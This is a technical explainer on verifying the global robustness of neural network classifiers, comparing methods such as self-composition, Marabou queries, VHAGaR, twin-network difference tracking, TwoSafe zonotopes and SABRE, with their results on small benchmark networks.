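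*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding errors can invalidate certificates in practice. The paper's method searches within the certified radius for inputs that get a different class because of rounding. It succeeded in more than 50% of attempts against randomly generated linear classifiers. On classifiers trained on MNIST, success rates reached 23% for a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and 15% for a neural network. Computing the size of the change to an input also involves rounding, and under a stricter way of computing it, the rates were lower but still above zero.

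Linear classifiers are especially vulnerable because their certified radius can be the exact distance to the boundary, which leaves no margin for error. Certified radii for neural networks are usually smaller than the exact distance, but the 15% figure shows that this margin is not always enough.

Such a rounding failure does much less damage than the faulty Lipschitz routine. For a linear classifier with an exact certificate, an attacker who could exceed the radius by a tiny amount would succeed anyway. The faulty routine, by contrast, certified a radius of 1.58 for images that had no such protection. Reducing each certified radius slightly would deal with ordinary rounding errors, but proving that the reduction is enough would require a limit on how much error can build up in that network on that hardware.

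## How is global robustness checked by composing a network with itself?

A verifier can check the whole network before anyone uses it, whereas a run-time certifier checks each answer as the system gives it. Global robustness compares two runs, but most verifiers analyze only one at a time. The usual solution is self-composition, which Reluplex already used for its global checks.

Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk introduced self-composition in 2004 to check that programs do not leak secrets. They joined a program to a copy of itself with separate variables, so that one run of the pair contains two runs of the program. For a network f, the composed network takes two inputs side by side and returns both outputs:

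(x, x′) ↦ (f(x), f(x′)).

The copies have the same weights and no connections between them. The user adds the condition that x and x′ lie within ε of each other, then uses the verifier to check whether the outputs can conflict. If the verifier proves that they cannot, the network is globally robust. Any solution it finds is a conflicting pair.

For the asymmetric confidence form on the one-dimensional example classifier, with ε = 1.5 and a threshold of 0.75, a conflict for class A is a solution of

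x > 1.099, x′ < 0 and x − x′ ≤ 1.5.

The first condition requires the confidence at x to exceed the threshold, and the second requires x′ to be in class B. The earlier counterexample, x = 1.1 and x′ = −0.4, satisfies all three conditions. At a threshold of 0.82, the first condition becomes x > 1.516. Together with x′ < 0, this gives x − x′ > 1.516, which contradicts the third condition, so no counterexample exists. The case where x is in class B is the same with the signs reversed.

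### Why the search is harder than a local one

The two difficulties that Katz and colleagues had with Reluplex, twice as many ReLUs and a domain that leaves more of them undecided, both increase the number of cases exponentially. A verifier that tries every combination faces about a million cases with 20 undecided ReLUs and about a trillion with 40. At a million cases a second, the time grows from about one second to about 12 days.

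Many verifiers begin by computing a range for every neuron, which also loses the relation between the two copies. If the example classifier's inputs run from −10 to 10, the logit of A has that same range in both copies. The ranges alone would allow the two logits to differ by 20, although inputs within 1.5 of each other can only make them differ by 1.5. In a deep network, the solver has to recover this relation through every layer.

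These difficulties are consistent with Wurm's result that local robustness and the global (ε, δ) form are both co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every false claim has a refutation that a computer can check quickly. To refute a global (ε, δ) claim, one can list which ReLUs are active in each copy and name the output that moves by more than δ. Given this list, the remaining conditions are linear, and a linear programming solver can quickly check whether any pair of inputs meets them. The list is twice as long as for a local claim, but this does not change the complexity class.

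To prove that the global problem is also as hard as any in co-NP, Wurm translates 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies k clauses of three terms each. Some input always makes the network output 0. If a satisfying choice exists, the output can also reach k; otherwise it never exceeds k − 1. Deciding whether two outputs can differ by more than k − ½ would therefore solve 3-SAT.

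Wurm proves that the global Lipschitz property is co-NP-hard but does not prove that it belongs to co-NP. All of these results are for the worst case, so they do not predict how long a verifier will take on a particular network.

### Building the property into the network

Many verifiers accept only a narrow type of question, such as whether a network's output is at least 0 for every input in a box. Boetius and Leue turn global properties into questions of this type by adding two small auxiliary networks:

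1. An input network turns each point of a box into a pair of inputs to compare.
2. Two copies of the network under test process the pair.
3. A satisfaction network reads the inputs and outputs and computes one number, which is at least 0 exactly when the pair satisfies the property.

Joined together, these parts form one large network with a box of inputs and a single output. Nobody trains the auxiliary networks. The designer writes them by hand, and they express the property exactly, using ReLUs to compute maxima, minima and absolute values:

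max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b) and |a| = max(a, −a).

For the (ε, δ) form, the box contains every input x together with every change t whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε. The input network returns x and x′, where x′ is x + t, moved back inside the domain if necessary. The satisfaction network subtracts from δ the largest change in any output. On the example classifier with ε = δ = 1.5, it computes 1.5 − |x − x′|, which is never negative, so the property holds.

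Other properties need different auxiliary networks:

| Property | Pairs to compare | Condition for a result of at least 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded output change (ε, δ) | Inputs within ε | max\|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)\| ≤ δ |
| Robustness with abstention | Inputs within ε | ⊥ has the top score for either input, or one class has the top score for both |
| Lipschitz bound K in the ℓ∞ norm | Any two inputs | max\|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)\| ≤ K · max\|xⱼ − x′ⱼ\| |
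| Monotonicity: output i never rises with feature j | Inputs equal except that xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ | fᵢ(x′) ≤ fᵢ(x) |

The satisfaction network has to read the inputs as well as the outputs because, for the Lipschitz property, the permitted change in output depends on how far apart the inputs are. For monotonicity, the input network sorts the two values of feature j so that the smaller one always goes to x.

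Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity lets the other features differ between the two inputs, which makes it much stricter than intended. If two inputs had the same value of feature j, the formula would require equal outputs whatever their other features were, so the output could depend only on j. Giving both inputs the same values for the other features, as in the table, restores the usual meaning.

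This construction lets a general verifier check a property for which nobody has written a specialised verifier. It also lets researchers compare general and specialised verifiers on the same task. However, it does not make the search easier, and Boetius and Leue acknowledge that specialised techniques are still necessary.

### The query sent to Marabou

The confidence forms are harder to encode because softmax uses exponentials, while ReLUs, maxima and minima can only produce piecewise linear functions. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues built a verifier for the asymmetric form on top of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They use Marabou to search for a pair of inputs that violates the definition, where x and x′ are within the tolerances, the confidence at x is above the threshold τ, and the network assigns the two inputs different classes.

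Marabou's language cannot express "the class with the largest output" or require two values to differ. Athavale and colleagues therefore send a separate query for each class c. Each query requires c's output to equal the maximum in one copy of the network and to be below the maximum in the other. The property holds if none of these queries has a solution.

### Approximating softmax

The confidence at x still needs an approximation that Marabou can handle. Suppose there are n classes, c is one of them, and M is the largest logit among the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^(z_c) gives

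softmax_c = 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of e^(z_j − z_c) over the other classes j.

S has n − 1 terms, and the largest is e^(M − z_c). So S is at least e^(M − z_c) and at most (n − 1)e^(M − z_c), which equals e^(M − z_c + ln(n − 1)). Writing Sig(t) for the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), we get

Sig(z_c − M − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax_c ≤ Sig(z_c − M).

The lower bound should have a minus sign before the logarithm, not the plus sign that Athavale and colleagues print. With three equal logits, for example, each class has a softmax value of 1/3. The formula gives exactly 1/3 with a minus sign but 2/3 with a plus sign, which is too large for a lower bound. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the error bound derived later in the paper matches the minus sign. With two classes the sign doesn't matter, since ln 1 = 0 and the two bounds coincide.

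The sigmoid is a curve, so the verifier replaces it with straight segments that stay within δ of it. Here δ is the approximation error, not a limit on the change in the outputs. With δ = 0.005, this takes 35 segments. The verifier then uses the lower bound, reduced by δ, in place of the true confidence.

### How much confidence the approximation loses

Let m = e^(M − z_c), which lies between 0 and 1 when c is the predicted class. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on softmax is

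1/(1 + m) − 1/(1 + (n − 1)m).

It is largest at m = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)². Adding 2δ for the straight segments gives the total error bound b.

The soundness theorem in the paper states that if the approximate network satisfies the property at the threshold τ − b, the real network satisfies it at τ. Any input whose real confidence is above τ has an approximate confidence above τ − b, so the query cannot miss it. The theorem also requires the approximate confidence to be above ½. This ensures that the approximate and real networks predict the same class at x, because only one class can have a softmax value above ½. To use the theorem, τ therefore has to be at least ½ + b:

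| Classes | (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² | Lowest threshold the theorem can guarantee, with δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.5 | None (it would have to be 1.01) |

Suppose a network has ten classes and its highest logit exceeds the second-highest by 1.10. Its confidence could be almost 0.75 if the other eight logits are very low, or 0.25 if they all equal the second-highest. The approximation has to use 0.25. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only two to five classes, so it cannot verify an ordinary digit classifier.

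Their proof also has a small gap. It uses the ½ condition to conclude that the approximate and real networks agree at x′ as well as at x, but the network's confidence at x′ may be low. Comparing the two classes by their logits would close the gap, since softmax preserves their order.

The upper bound on softmax would avoid the loss altogether. If the real confidence is above τ, the predicted class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). A verifier could check every input that meets this condition, which is linear and needs no sigmoid. These inputs would include all those with confidence above τ, so a proof would hold at τ itself for any number of classes. They would also include some less confident inputs, so the verifier might report a pair that does not violate the property.

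### Results on four small networks

Athavale and colleagues tested their verifier on four fully connected networks with up to 50 neurons each. The networks predict whether a person is a good credit risk (German Credit), earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), will pass the bar exam (Law School) or is likely to reoffend (COMPAS).

| Network | Classes | Accuracy | Global robustness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
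| German Credit | 2 | 71% | Counterexamples below 0.7, proofs above 0.75 | 45 seconds to find the threshold of 0.75 |
| Adult | 2 | 77% | Proofs above 0.5 | At most 50 seconds |
| Law School | 2 | 94% | Proofs above 0.5 | At most 50 seconds |
| COMPAS | 3 | 74% | Proofs above 0.5 | At most 50 seconds |

The paper treats the two-class results as exact, but the straight segments add an error of 0.01, so the theorem supports thresholds of 0.76 and 0.51. For COMPAS, it is unclear whether the reported 0.5 allows for the error. If 0.5 was the threshold in the query, the guarantee starts at about 0.68.

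The results for Adult and Law School are suspiciously strong. With two classes, every input off the decision boundary has confidence above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts almost no inputs. The objection to the plain definition then applies again, and a network can pass only if its numerical features hardly ever change the predicted class. Adult's accuracy fits this explanation, since a network that always predicted "at most $50,000" would be right about 76% of the time.

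The German Credit results raise a similar doubt because the tested distances went up to 1. If the numerical features are scaled from 0 to 1, that distance allows any change to them. A proof at that distance would then mean that these features make no difference to the class wherever confidence is above 0.75. The proofs may well be correct, but they are weak evidence about networks that depend more on numerical features.

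The same verifier can check fairness by requiring the sensitive attribute to differ between the two inputs. At a threshold of 0.5, it proved the German Credit network fair for gender in 10 seconds and for age in 11 seconds. The COMPAS network failed for gender at every threshold. For ethnicity, Marabou found counterexamples at 0.5 and 0.99 in under 30 seconds each, but took almost three hours to prove fairness at 0.999.

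Athavale and colleagues then ran the real COMPAS network on a reported pair and found a confidence of 0.969. So two people who differ in ethnicity but are otherwise similar can get different predictions even when the network is that confident about one of them. Because of the approximation, it is unclear whether this can also happen at confidences between 0.969 and 0.999.

### Finding the smallest safe margin

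VHAGaR, the verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, does not use softmax because their definition uses the margin between logits. It computes the minimal globally robust bound, which is the smallest margin at which every input keeps its class.

Stated this way, the problem contains a condition on infinitely many inputs, which standard optimisation programs cannot handle. VHAGaR therefore searches for the largest margin at which some input still changes class. This margin differs from the answer to the original problem only by the smallest step the computer can represent.

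The search takes the form of a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets one such variable, a, as a switch. If the ReLU's input v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four constraints determine its output z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u·a and z ≤ v − l(1 − a).

The constraints force z to equal v when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. The program includes them for both copies of the network. It also requires the second input to be an allowed perturbation of the first, and the second copy to predict a chosen wrong class. The solver then maximizes the first copy's margin. VHAGaR solves one such program for each wrong class.

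### Linking the two copies

Many perturbations create simple relations between the copies, and VHAGaR adds these to the program. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a perturbation that turns one pixel black, applied to a network with 16 input pixels and six ReLUs.

1. The other 15 pixels are equal in both copies.
2. Three of the four ReLUs in the first layer do not read the altered pixel, so their outputs and switches are also equal in both copies.
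3. The fourth reads it with a positive weight. Blackening the pixel can only lower this ReLU's output, so it cannot be active in the second copy unless it is active in the first.
4. In the next layer, one ReLU reads the fourth with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. The first can therefore only fall and the second can only rise.

Without these relations, the 12 switches allow 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. With them, each of the three equal pairs has two possible settings and each of the three ordered pairs has three, which leaves 2³ × 3³ = 216 combinations.

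An ε-ball in the ℓ∞ norm creates no such relations at the input, because every pixel can increase or decrease. VHAGaR can still find some deeper in the network by calculating whether a neuron's value in one copy is always at least as large as in the other. If it misses a relation, the search takes longer but remains sound. These relations give only the order of the two values, while newer verifiers directly bound the difference between them.

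### Bounds that improve with time

The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the answer and can stop at any time. The lower bound comes from an actual conflicting pair, and the solver has proved that no such pair exists for margins above the upper bound. We don't know whether one exists for margins between the two bounds.

To raise the lower bound quickly, VHAGaR first runs an attack that starts from up to 10,000 images and random inputs with a wide range of margins. The attack alters these inputs to increase their margins while looking for perturbations that change their class. The best result becomes the starting lower bound. If a ReLU is in the same state, active or inactive, for more than 95% of the successful inputs, VHAGaR also passes that state to the solver as a hint.

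On one digit classifier with 540 neurons, the two bounds met within 72 seconds. With the basic encoding alone, they were still far apart after ten minutes. Across all experiments, the relations and the attack made VHAGaR 78.6 times faster.

### Results and what they cover

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with Marabou, which they adapted to search for the same bound. They gave each tool three hours per problem and expressed the bounds as percentages of the largest margin that any input can produce for the class. The gap between the lower and upper bounds averaged 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was about 131 times faster. Marabou's upper bounds for the digit classifiers were all above 100%, so they guarantee nothing, because no input has a margin that large.

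Sampling was over 100 times faster than VHAGaR, but it can only find conflicts, so it provides no upper bound. Even with 70,000 images from a data set, its lower bounds were on average about nine times smaller than VHAGaR's.

The networks had between 20 and 2,077 neurons, compared with a few dozen for Reluplex's global checks. The table shows some results for handwritten digits, averaged over pairs of classes. The last column gives the largest margin of any image in the data set, on the same scale.

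| Neurons | Perturbation | VHAGaR's bounds | Minutes | Largest margin in the data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 57–58% | 3.9 | 73% |
| 100 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 | 73% |
| 550 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 | 30% |
| 550 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 49–59% | 166 | 30% |
| 550 | Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 0.8 | 30% |
| 550 | Rotation by 10° | 80–81% | 1.6 | 30% |
| 2,077 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 | 42% |

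Size alone does not determine the difficulty. The network with 2,077 neurons took five minutes at a radius of 0.05, while the one with 550 ran out of time. (The network with 100 neurons had adversarial training.)

A guarantee covers an image only if its margin is at least as large as the upper bound. For the corner square, the guarantee covers images with margins of at least 9%. For rotation, the bound is over 80% but no image has a margin above about 30%, so the guarantee covers none of them. More computing time would not help, because even the lower bound is higher than every image's margin.

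The bound depends on the worst input anywhere in the pixel space, which may be meaningless noise, so it does not mean that rotating an ordinary digit usually fools the network.

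## How do newer verifiers track the difference between two runs?

Bounding two copies of a network separately ignores how close their inputs are, so the resulting bound on the difference between their outputs can be much too loose. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1.5 and 1.5 in both copies, and the two values differ by at most 0.15. The ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1.5 in each copy, so subtracting one range from the other gives a difference anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. But a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the outputs differ by at most 0.15, a tenth of the calculated bound.

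This ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input can be positive or negative. In a deep network with many unstable ReLUs, the calculated difference can become too large to be useful in a proof. Newer verifiers avoid most of this loss of precision by calculating with the differences directly.

### A variable for each difference

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, give every neuron an extra variable equal to its value in the second copy of the network minus its value in the first. Their verifier bounds these differences layer by layer, starting at the input, where each lies between −ε and ε.

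Multiplying by weights is the easy step. If a layer turns the vector z into v = Wz + b, subtracting the two copies gives

Δv = WΔz.

The constant b cancels out. If a neuron computes x₁ + 0.5x₂ and each input can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, Δv lies between −0.15 and 0.15, as in the example above.

The ReLU step is harder, because the difference in the output depends on the value v as well as on Δv:

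Δz = ReLU(v + Δv) − ReLU(v).

If Δv is positive, Δz can be anything from 0 (when both copies are inactive) to Δv (when both are active). If Δv is negative, Δz lies between Δv and 0. On a graph of Δz against Δv, the possible points form two triangles that touch at the origin. A linear programming solver cannot work with this shape, so Wang and colleagues enclose it between two straight lines. If Δv lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the lines are

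l(u − Δv)/(u − l) ≤ Δz ≤ u(Δv − l)/(u − l).

With l = −0.15 and u = 0.15, the limits are exact at both ends. At Δv = 0, they allow any Δz from −0.075 to 0.075, although equal inputs always give equal outputs. The verifier therefore still loses some precision, but much less than before.

Wang and colleagues show the benefit of tracking differences on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1. One hidden neuron receives x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the other receives −0.5x₁ + x₂. The network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's and applies a ReLU to the result. If each input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. Bounding the two copies of the network separately, one layer at a time, gives a limit of 1.5. Tracking the differences reduces it to 0.3, and applying the linear limits to the whole network at once reduces it to 0.275.

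### From twin networks to RaVeN

For larger networks, Wang and colleagues keep each calculation small by bounding one neuron at a time, using only the two or three layers before it. They also treat some ReLUs exactly, choosing those whose linear limits are furthest apart. Treating more ReLUs exactly tightens the bounds but lengthens the search.

The first tests used small networks that predict cars' fuel consumption. With 32 hidden neurons, Reluplex had not finished after 24 hours, a mixed-integer program took 74 seconds, and the new method took 5 seconds to find a bound 40% above the exact value. With 64 neurons, neither exact method finished within a day, while the new one took 50 seconds.

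Analyzing the largest network, a digit classifier, took 3.5 hours at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. (The paper lists 5,824 hidden neurons for it in the results but 7,176 in the text.) Wang and colleagues proved that one of its outputs can change by at most 1.521, and an attack found a change of 0.519. For a second output, the two figures were 1.175 and 0.407. The true limits lie between these figures, so the proved bounds may be up to about three times the true limits.

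These bounds apply to scores rather than classes, so they rule out a switch from the first of these two classes to the second only if an image's first score exceeds its second by more than 1.521 + 1.175, or about 2.7. The paper doesn't report how many real digits have such a margin.

A bound on the output change is more directly useful when the output is a quantity. Wang and colleagues simulated a car that follows another and uses a network to estimate the distance between them from camera images. They calculated that the car stays safe if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14, on a scale where safe distances run from 0.5 to 1.9. For image changes of up to 2/255, their verifier proved that the estimate changes by at most 0.0568. Adding the largest error on unaltered images in their data set, 0.0730, gives 0.1298, which is below the limit.

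In over 1,000 minutes of simulated driving under attack at 2/255, the error never exceeded 0.14. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state. The argument is only partly a proof, because 0.0730 is the worst error in a sample of images, and the error could be larger on other images. But a local certificate could not replace the global part, since nobody knows in advance which images the camera will record.

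RaVeN, which Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, uses the same linear limits and adds a case analysis. Fukuda and colleagues summarise how it works. The verifier also keeps bounds on each copy's own values, and these often settle the difference exactly:

- If a ReLU is inactive in both copies, Δz is 0.
- If it is active in both, Δz equals Δv.
- If it is active in only one copy, the size of Δz is that copy's own value.

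RaVeN needs the linear limits only for the remaining ReLUs. It was developed mainly to check whether one fixed perturbation can make a network misclassify a whole set of given images, but Fukuda and colleagues apply it to global robustness.

### What a zonotope adds

Athavale and colleagues built their 2026 verifier, TwoSafe, on zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and several fixed vectors, called generators. Each point in the set is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In one dimension, for example, 0.5 + 0.5t describes the interval from 0 to 1 as t ranges from −1 to 1.

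Zonotopes preserve relations that plain ranges lose. If two quantities both equal 0.5 + 0.5t, their difference is 0, but their ranges alone would allow a difference of 1. Multiplying by weights and adding constants preserves these relations, as does a ReLU that is always active or always inactive.

An unstable ReLU bends the set, so the verifier has to approximate the result and add a new generator for the error. Suppose the ReLU's input is t. The output is always within 0.25 of 0.5t + 0.25, so the verifier writes it as 0.5t + 0.25 + 0.25s, where s is a new number between −1 and 1.

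Each of the two copies of the network adds its own error generator. Even if both copies receive the same input, subtracting one result from the other leaves 0.25s − 0.25s′, which can be as large as 0.5. The remedy is again to track the difference separately, using a third zonotope. Teuber and colleagues developed this method in 2025 to check whether two different networks, such as an original and a compressed version, give equivalent answers to the same input. For global robustness, the network is the same and the inputs differ, so Athavale and colleagues had to find a new way to describe the inputs.

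### Encoding two close inputs

The three zonotopes have to describe every pair of inputs within ε of each other, and preferably no other pairs. Athavale and colleagues illustrate why this is difficult, using a single input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. In the table, t, s and r are independent numbers between −1 and 1.

| Encoding | First input x | Second input x′ | Difference x − x′ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
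| Shared generator | 0.5 + 0.5t | 0.5 + 0.5t | 0.1s | Unsound |
| Independent inputs | 0.5 + 0.5t | 0.5 + 0.5s | 0.5t − 0.5s | Difference can reach 1 |
| Independent difference | 0.5 + 0.5t | 0.5 + 0.5s | 0.1r | No link between x and the difference |
| Added perturbation | 0.5 + 0.5t | 0.5 + 0.5t + 0.1s | −0.1s | x′ runs from −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Halo | 0.5 + 0.45t + 0.05s | 0.5 + 0.45t + 0.05r | 0.05s − 0.05r | Exact |

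With a shared generator, the first two expressions are always equal, so only pairs with x = x′ fit all three columns. The verifier would leave out the pair 0 and 0.1, and could declare a network robust even if it fails on that pair.

Making the two inputs independent is sound, but the difference can then be as large as 1, ten times the permitted amount. Giving the difference its own generator restores the limit of 0.1 but removes its connection to x. That connection matters because the rule for ReLUs combines the two. For example, the verifier may have to bound the difference minus half of x, which ranges from −0.6 to 0.1 if the difference is independent of x.

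Adding a perturbation to the first input is sound too, but the second input can then fall outside the domain. The verifier might report a violation at −0.1, an input that cannot occur. Shrinking the shared part to 0.4t would keep x′ between 0 and 1, but x would range only from 0.1 to 0.9, so the verifier would miss some pairs.

The halo encoding divides ε equally between the two inputs. They share the primary generator, 0.45t, which fixes a common point between 0.05 and 0.95. Each input can then move up to 0.05 from that point using its own secondary generator, so both stay between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1.

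Every permitted pair also has such a common point, and the midpoint usually works. For 0 and 0.1, the midpoint is 0.05, which is exactly 0.05 from each input. If the midpoint is closer than 0.05 to an end of the domain, the nearest permitted common point, 0.05 or 0.95, works instead. Athavale and colleagues checked the general proof with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. The encoding is also more precise than the independent ones, since the range for the difference minus half of x shrinks to between −0.55 and 0.05.

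### Checking confidence and splitting a problem

TwoSafe propagates the three zonotopes to the output and then checks whether the two copies can confidently predict different classes. For each pair of different classes, it uses a linear programming solver to check whether the first class can have the largest logit in one copy while the second has the largest in the other. Each of these logits must exceed all others in its copy by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and the outputs must be consistent with the difference zonotope. If no pair of classes has a solution, the symmetric confidence property holds. For the asymmetric form, the second copy's class only needs to have the largest logit, by any margin.

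Because this is a condition on the logits, TwoSafe does not need the softmax approximation that Athavale and colleagues' 2024 verifier uses, and its proofs hold at τ itself for any number of classes. It runs the network on both inputs before reporting a suspicious pair.

If the result is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the problem in two by halving the range of one generator. This keeps two close inputs together, whereas cutting the input domain can put them in different pieces. In the example, restricting t to its lower half gives inputs from 0 to 0.55, and the upper half gives inputs from 0.45 to 1. The pieces overlap by exactly ε, and any permitted pair fits into at least one of them because the pair's common point does.

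### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks, with a time limit of two hours per problem. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold proved at ε = 0.001 and how long that proof took. The lowest threshold they tried was 0.6.

| Network and task | Inputs | ReLUs | Asymmetric form | Symmetric form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School: predicting who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.6 (1.3 seconds) | 0.6 (2.0 seconds) |
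| LHC: classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80, in two layers | 0.9 (0.7 seconds) | 0.8 (58 seconds) |
| ACAS Xu: collision avoidance | 5 | 300, in six layers | 0.7 (6,742 seconds) | 0.6 (6,914 seconds) |
| HAR: recognising activities from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6 (1.4 seconds) | 0.6 (11 seconds) |

Each form had 20 problems, counting all the thresholds and radii. TwoSafe proved 12 of the asymmetric problems and 15 of the symmetric ones, and refuted one symmetric problem. The 2024 verifier settled only the two Law School problems in each set. On the larger networks, it ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples.

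At ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe refuted the symmetric form by finding two close inputs that the HAR network confidently assigns to different classes. This pair also violates the asymmetric form, so it settles an asymmetric problem that the paper lists as inconclusive. A proof of the asymmetric form also proves the symmetric form, and it was often much faster to obtain. On the LHC network at a threshold of 0.9, the asymmetric proof took 0.7 seconds and the symmetric one 38 seconds. It therefore makes sense to try the asymmetric form first, even for someone who needs only the symmetric guarantee.

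The number of ReLUs in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. TwoSafe verified the HAR network in seconds without splitting, but the symmetric ACAS Xu proof at 0.6 needed 168,798 splits. Approximation errors build up over ACAS Xu's six layers. The HAR network's training also penalised large weights, which tends to make networks easier to verify.

The guarantees cover very small changes. Each HAR sensor value ranges from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 is 1/2000 of the range. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the symmetric form only for thresholds of 0.9 and above. The ACAS Xu result is weaker still because it restricts three of the five inputs to narrow ranges, which excludes most flight situations. As mentioned earlier, it may not cover any inputs.

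### Fifteen ReLUs or fifty neurons?

The 2026 paper states that earlier verification of this kind reached only 15 ReLUs, whereas the 2024 paper describes networks with "up to 50 neurons". Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but the two figures most likely count different things. The 2024 paper's formal definition counts inputs and outputs as nodes, and its data sets have categorical features that take up several inputs each. A network with 15 ReLUs could therefore have 50 nodes in total. This is a guess, because the 2024 paper doesn't give its layer sizes.

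The choice of which earlier methods to compare against matters more than the choice between 15 and 50. Athavale and colleagues claim to verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, and say that global verifiers had been limited to "at most tens of neurons". That limit applies to verifiers that work with softmax confidence, but Wang and colleagues had bounded output changes for thousands of neurons in 2022, and VHAGaR had handled a network with 2,077.

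If VHAGaR's bound for every class is at most ln(τ/(1 − τ)), the network satisfies the asymmetric confidence form at τ. A direct comparison between VHAGaR and TwoSafe would therefore have been possible, and it would be a better measure of how much TwoSafe adds than the old figure of 15.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

RaVeN makes one pass through the network, and if its bounds are too loose, the result is inconclusive. The usual remedy is branch and bound, in which a verifier splits a problem into two cases, bounds each one, and keeps splitting any case that remains unsettled. Verifiers of local robustness usually split on whether a single ReLU is active or inactive. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation.

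Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, splits on a difference instead. It picks a neuron and considers the cases Δv ≤ 0 and Δv ≥ 0 separately. Each case contains one of the two triangles on the graph of Δz against Δv, and linear limits can enclose a triangle exactly. With Δv between −0.15 and 0.15, the original linear limits enclose twice the area of the two triangles, so the split removes half of the region, including the impossible points where equal inputs give unequal outputs.

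A triangle still contains impossible combinations. If Δv is 0.15, the triangle allows Δz to be anything from 0 to 0.15. Δv and v together determine Δz exactly, but splitting on the sign of Δv does not fix v. SABRE can therefore split on every difference in the network and still fail to prove a true claim. Splitting on single ReLUs in both copies would eventually remove all approximation, but it could take an impractical number of splits. Fukuda and colleagues accept this incompleteness because a difficult problem usually has more useful differences to split on than SABRE can handle within the time limit. They leave combining the two kinds of split for future work.

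A tiny network illustrates the advantage of splitting on a difference instead of a single neuron. Splitting on a single neuron leaves an output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, and splitting on a difference gives −0.067 to 0.15. The second range is puzzling because swapping the two inputs reverses the sign of every difference, so the true range has to be symmetric about 0. The figures probably describe only one of the two cases. The other case would then be its mirror image and the largest possible difference would still be 0.15, so the experiments are better evidence of the advantage than this example.

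### Choosing where to split

A network may have thousands of differences to split on, and solving the problem for each one would take too long. SABRE instead estimates the benefit of each split using the dual of its linear program, a companion problem whose value gives a valid limit on the output difference. Here, the limit is a sum with separate terms for each neuron.

1. SABRE calculates the terms for each neuron from the bounds it already has.
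2. It recalculates a neuron's terms as they would be after a split there.
3. It splits on the neuron whose terms improve the limit most.

The estimate takes very little time per neuron because it reuses numbers from the bounding step. Fukuda and colleagues tested how much it helps by replacing it with a random choice. Of the problems that RaVeN had left unsolved on a network that recognises traffic signs, random splitting solved 9 and SABRE solved 33.

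### Results on 817 problems

In each of the 817 test problems, the verifier must determine whether one chosen output can change by more than δ when the input changes by at most ε. RaVeN by itself solved 115. The other methods started from the problems RaVeN had failed to solve, and the table shows how many of these each one solved. The column for single-neuron splitting shows the better result of two versions on each network.

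| Network | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Added by single-neuron splitting | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

In total, SABRE added 204 solutions. Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 319 problems, or 39%. The time limits ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest photographs, so some of the other 498 problems might be solvable with more time.

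SABRE did worse than single-neuron splitting on CIFAR-10, seemingly because of the size of the differences between the two runs. At ε = 1/256, SABRE added 5 solutions and each version of single-neuron splitting added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and the others added 4 each. When two inputs are very close, the differences inside the network are small, so splitting on them removes little error. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more unstable ReLUs than the other image networks, so the approximation of each copy's own values may matter more.

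A second experiment supports this explanation. Fukuda and colleagues took 45 problems and varied the share of input values that could change. When an eighth of the values could change, SABRE solved 41 problems and the best alternative solved 40. When all of them could change, SABRE solved 24 and the best alternative solved 17.

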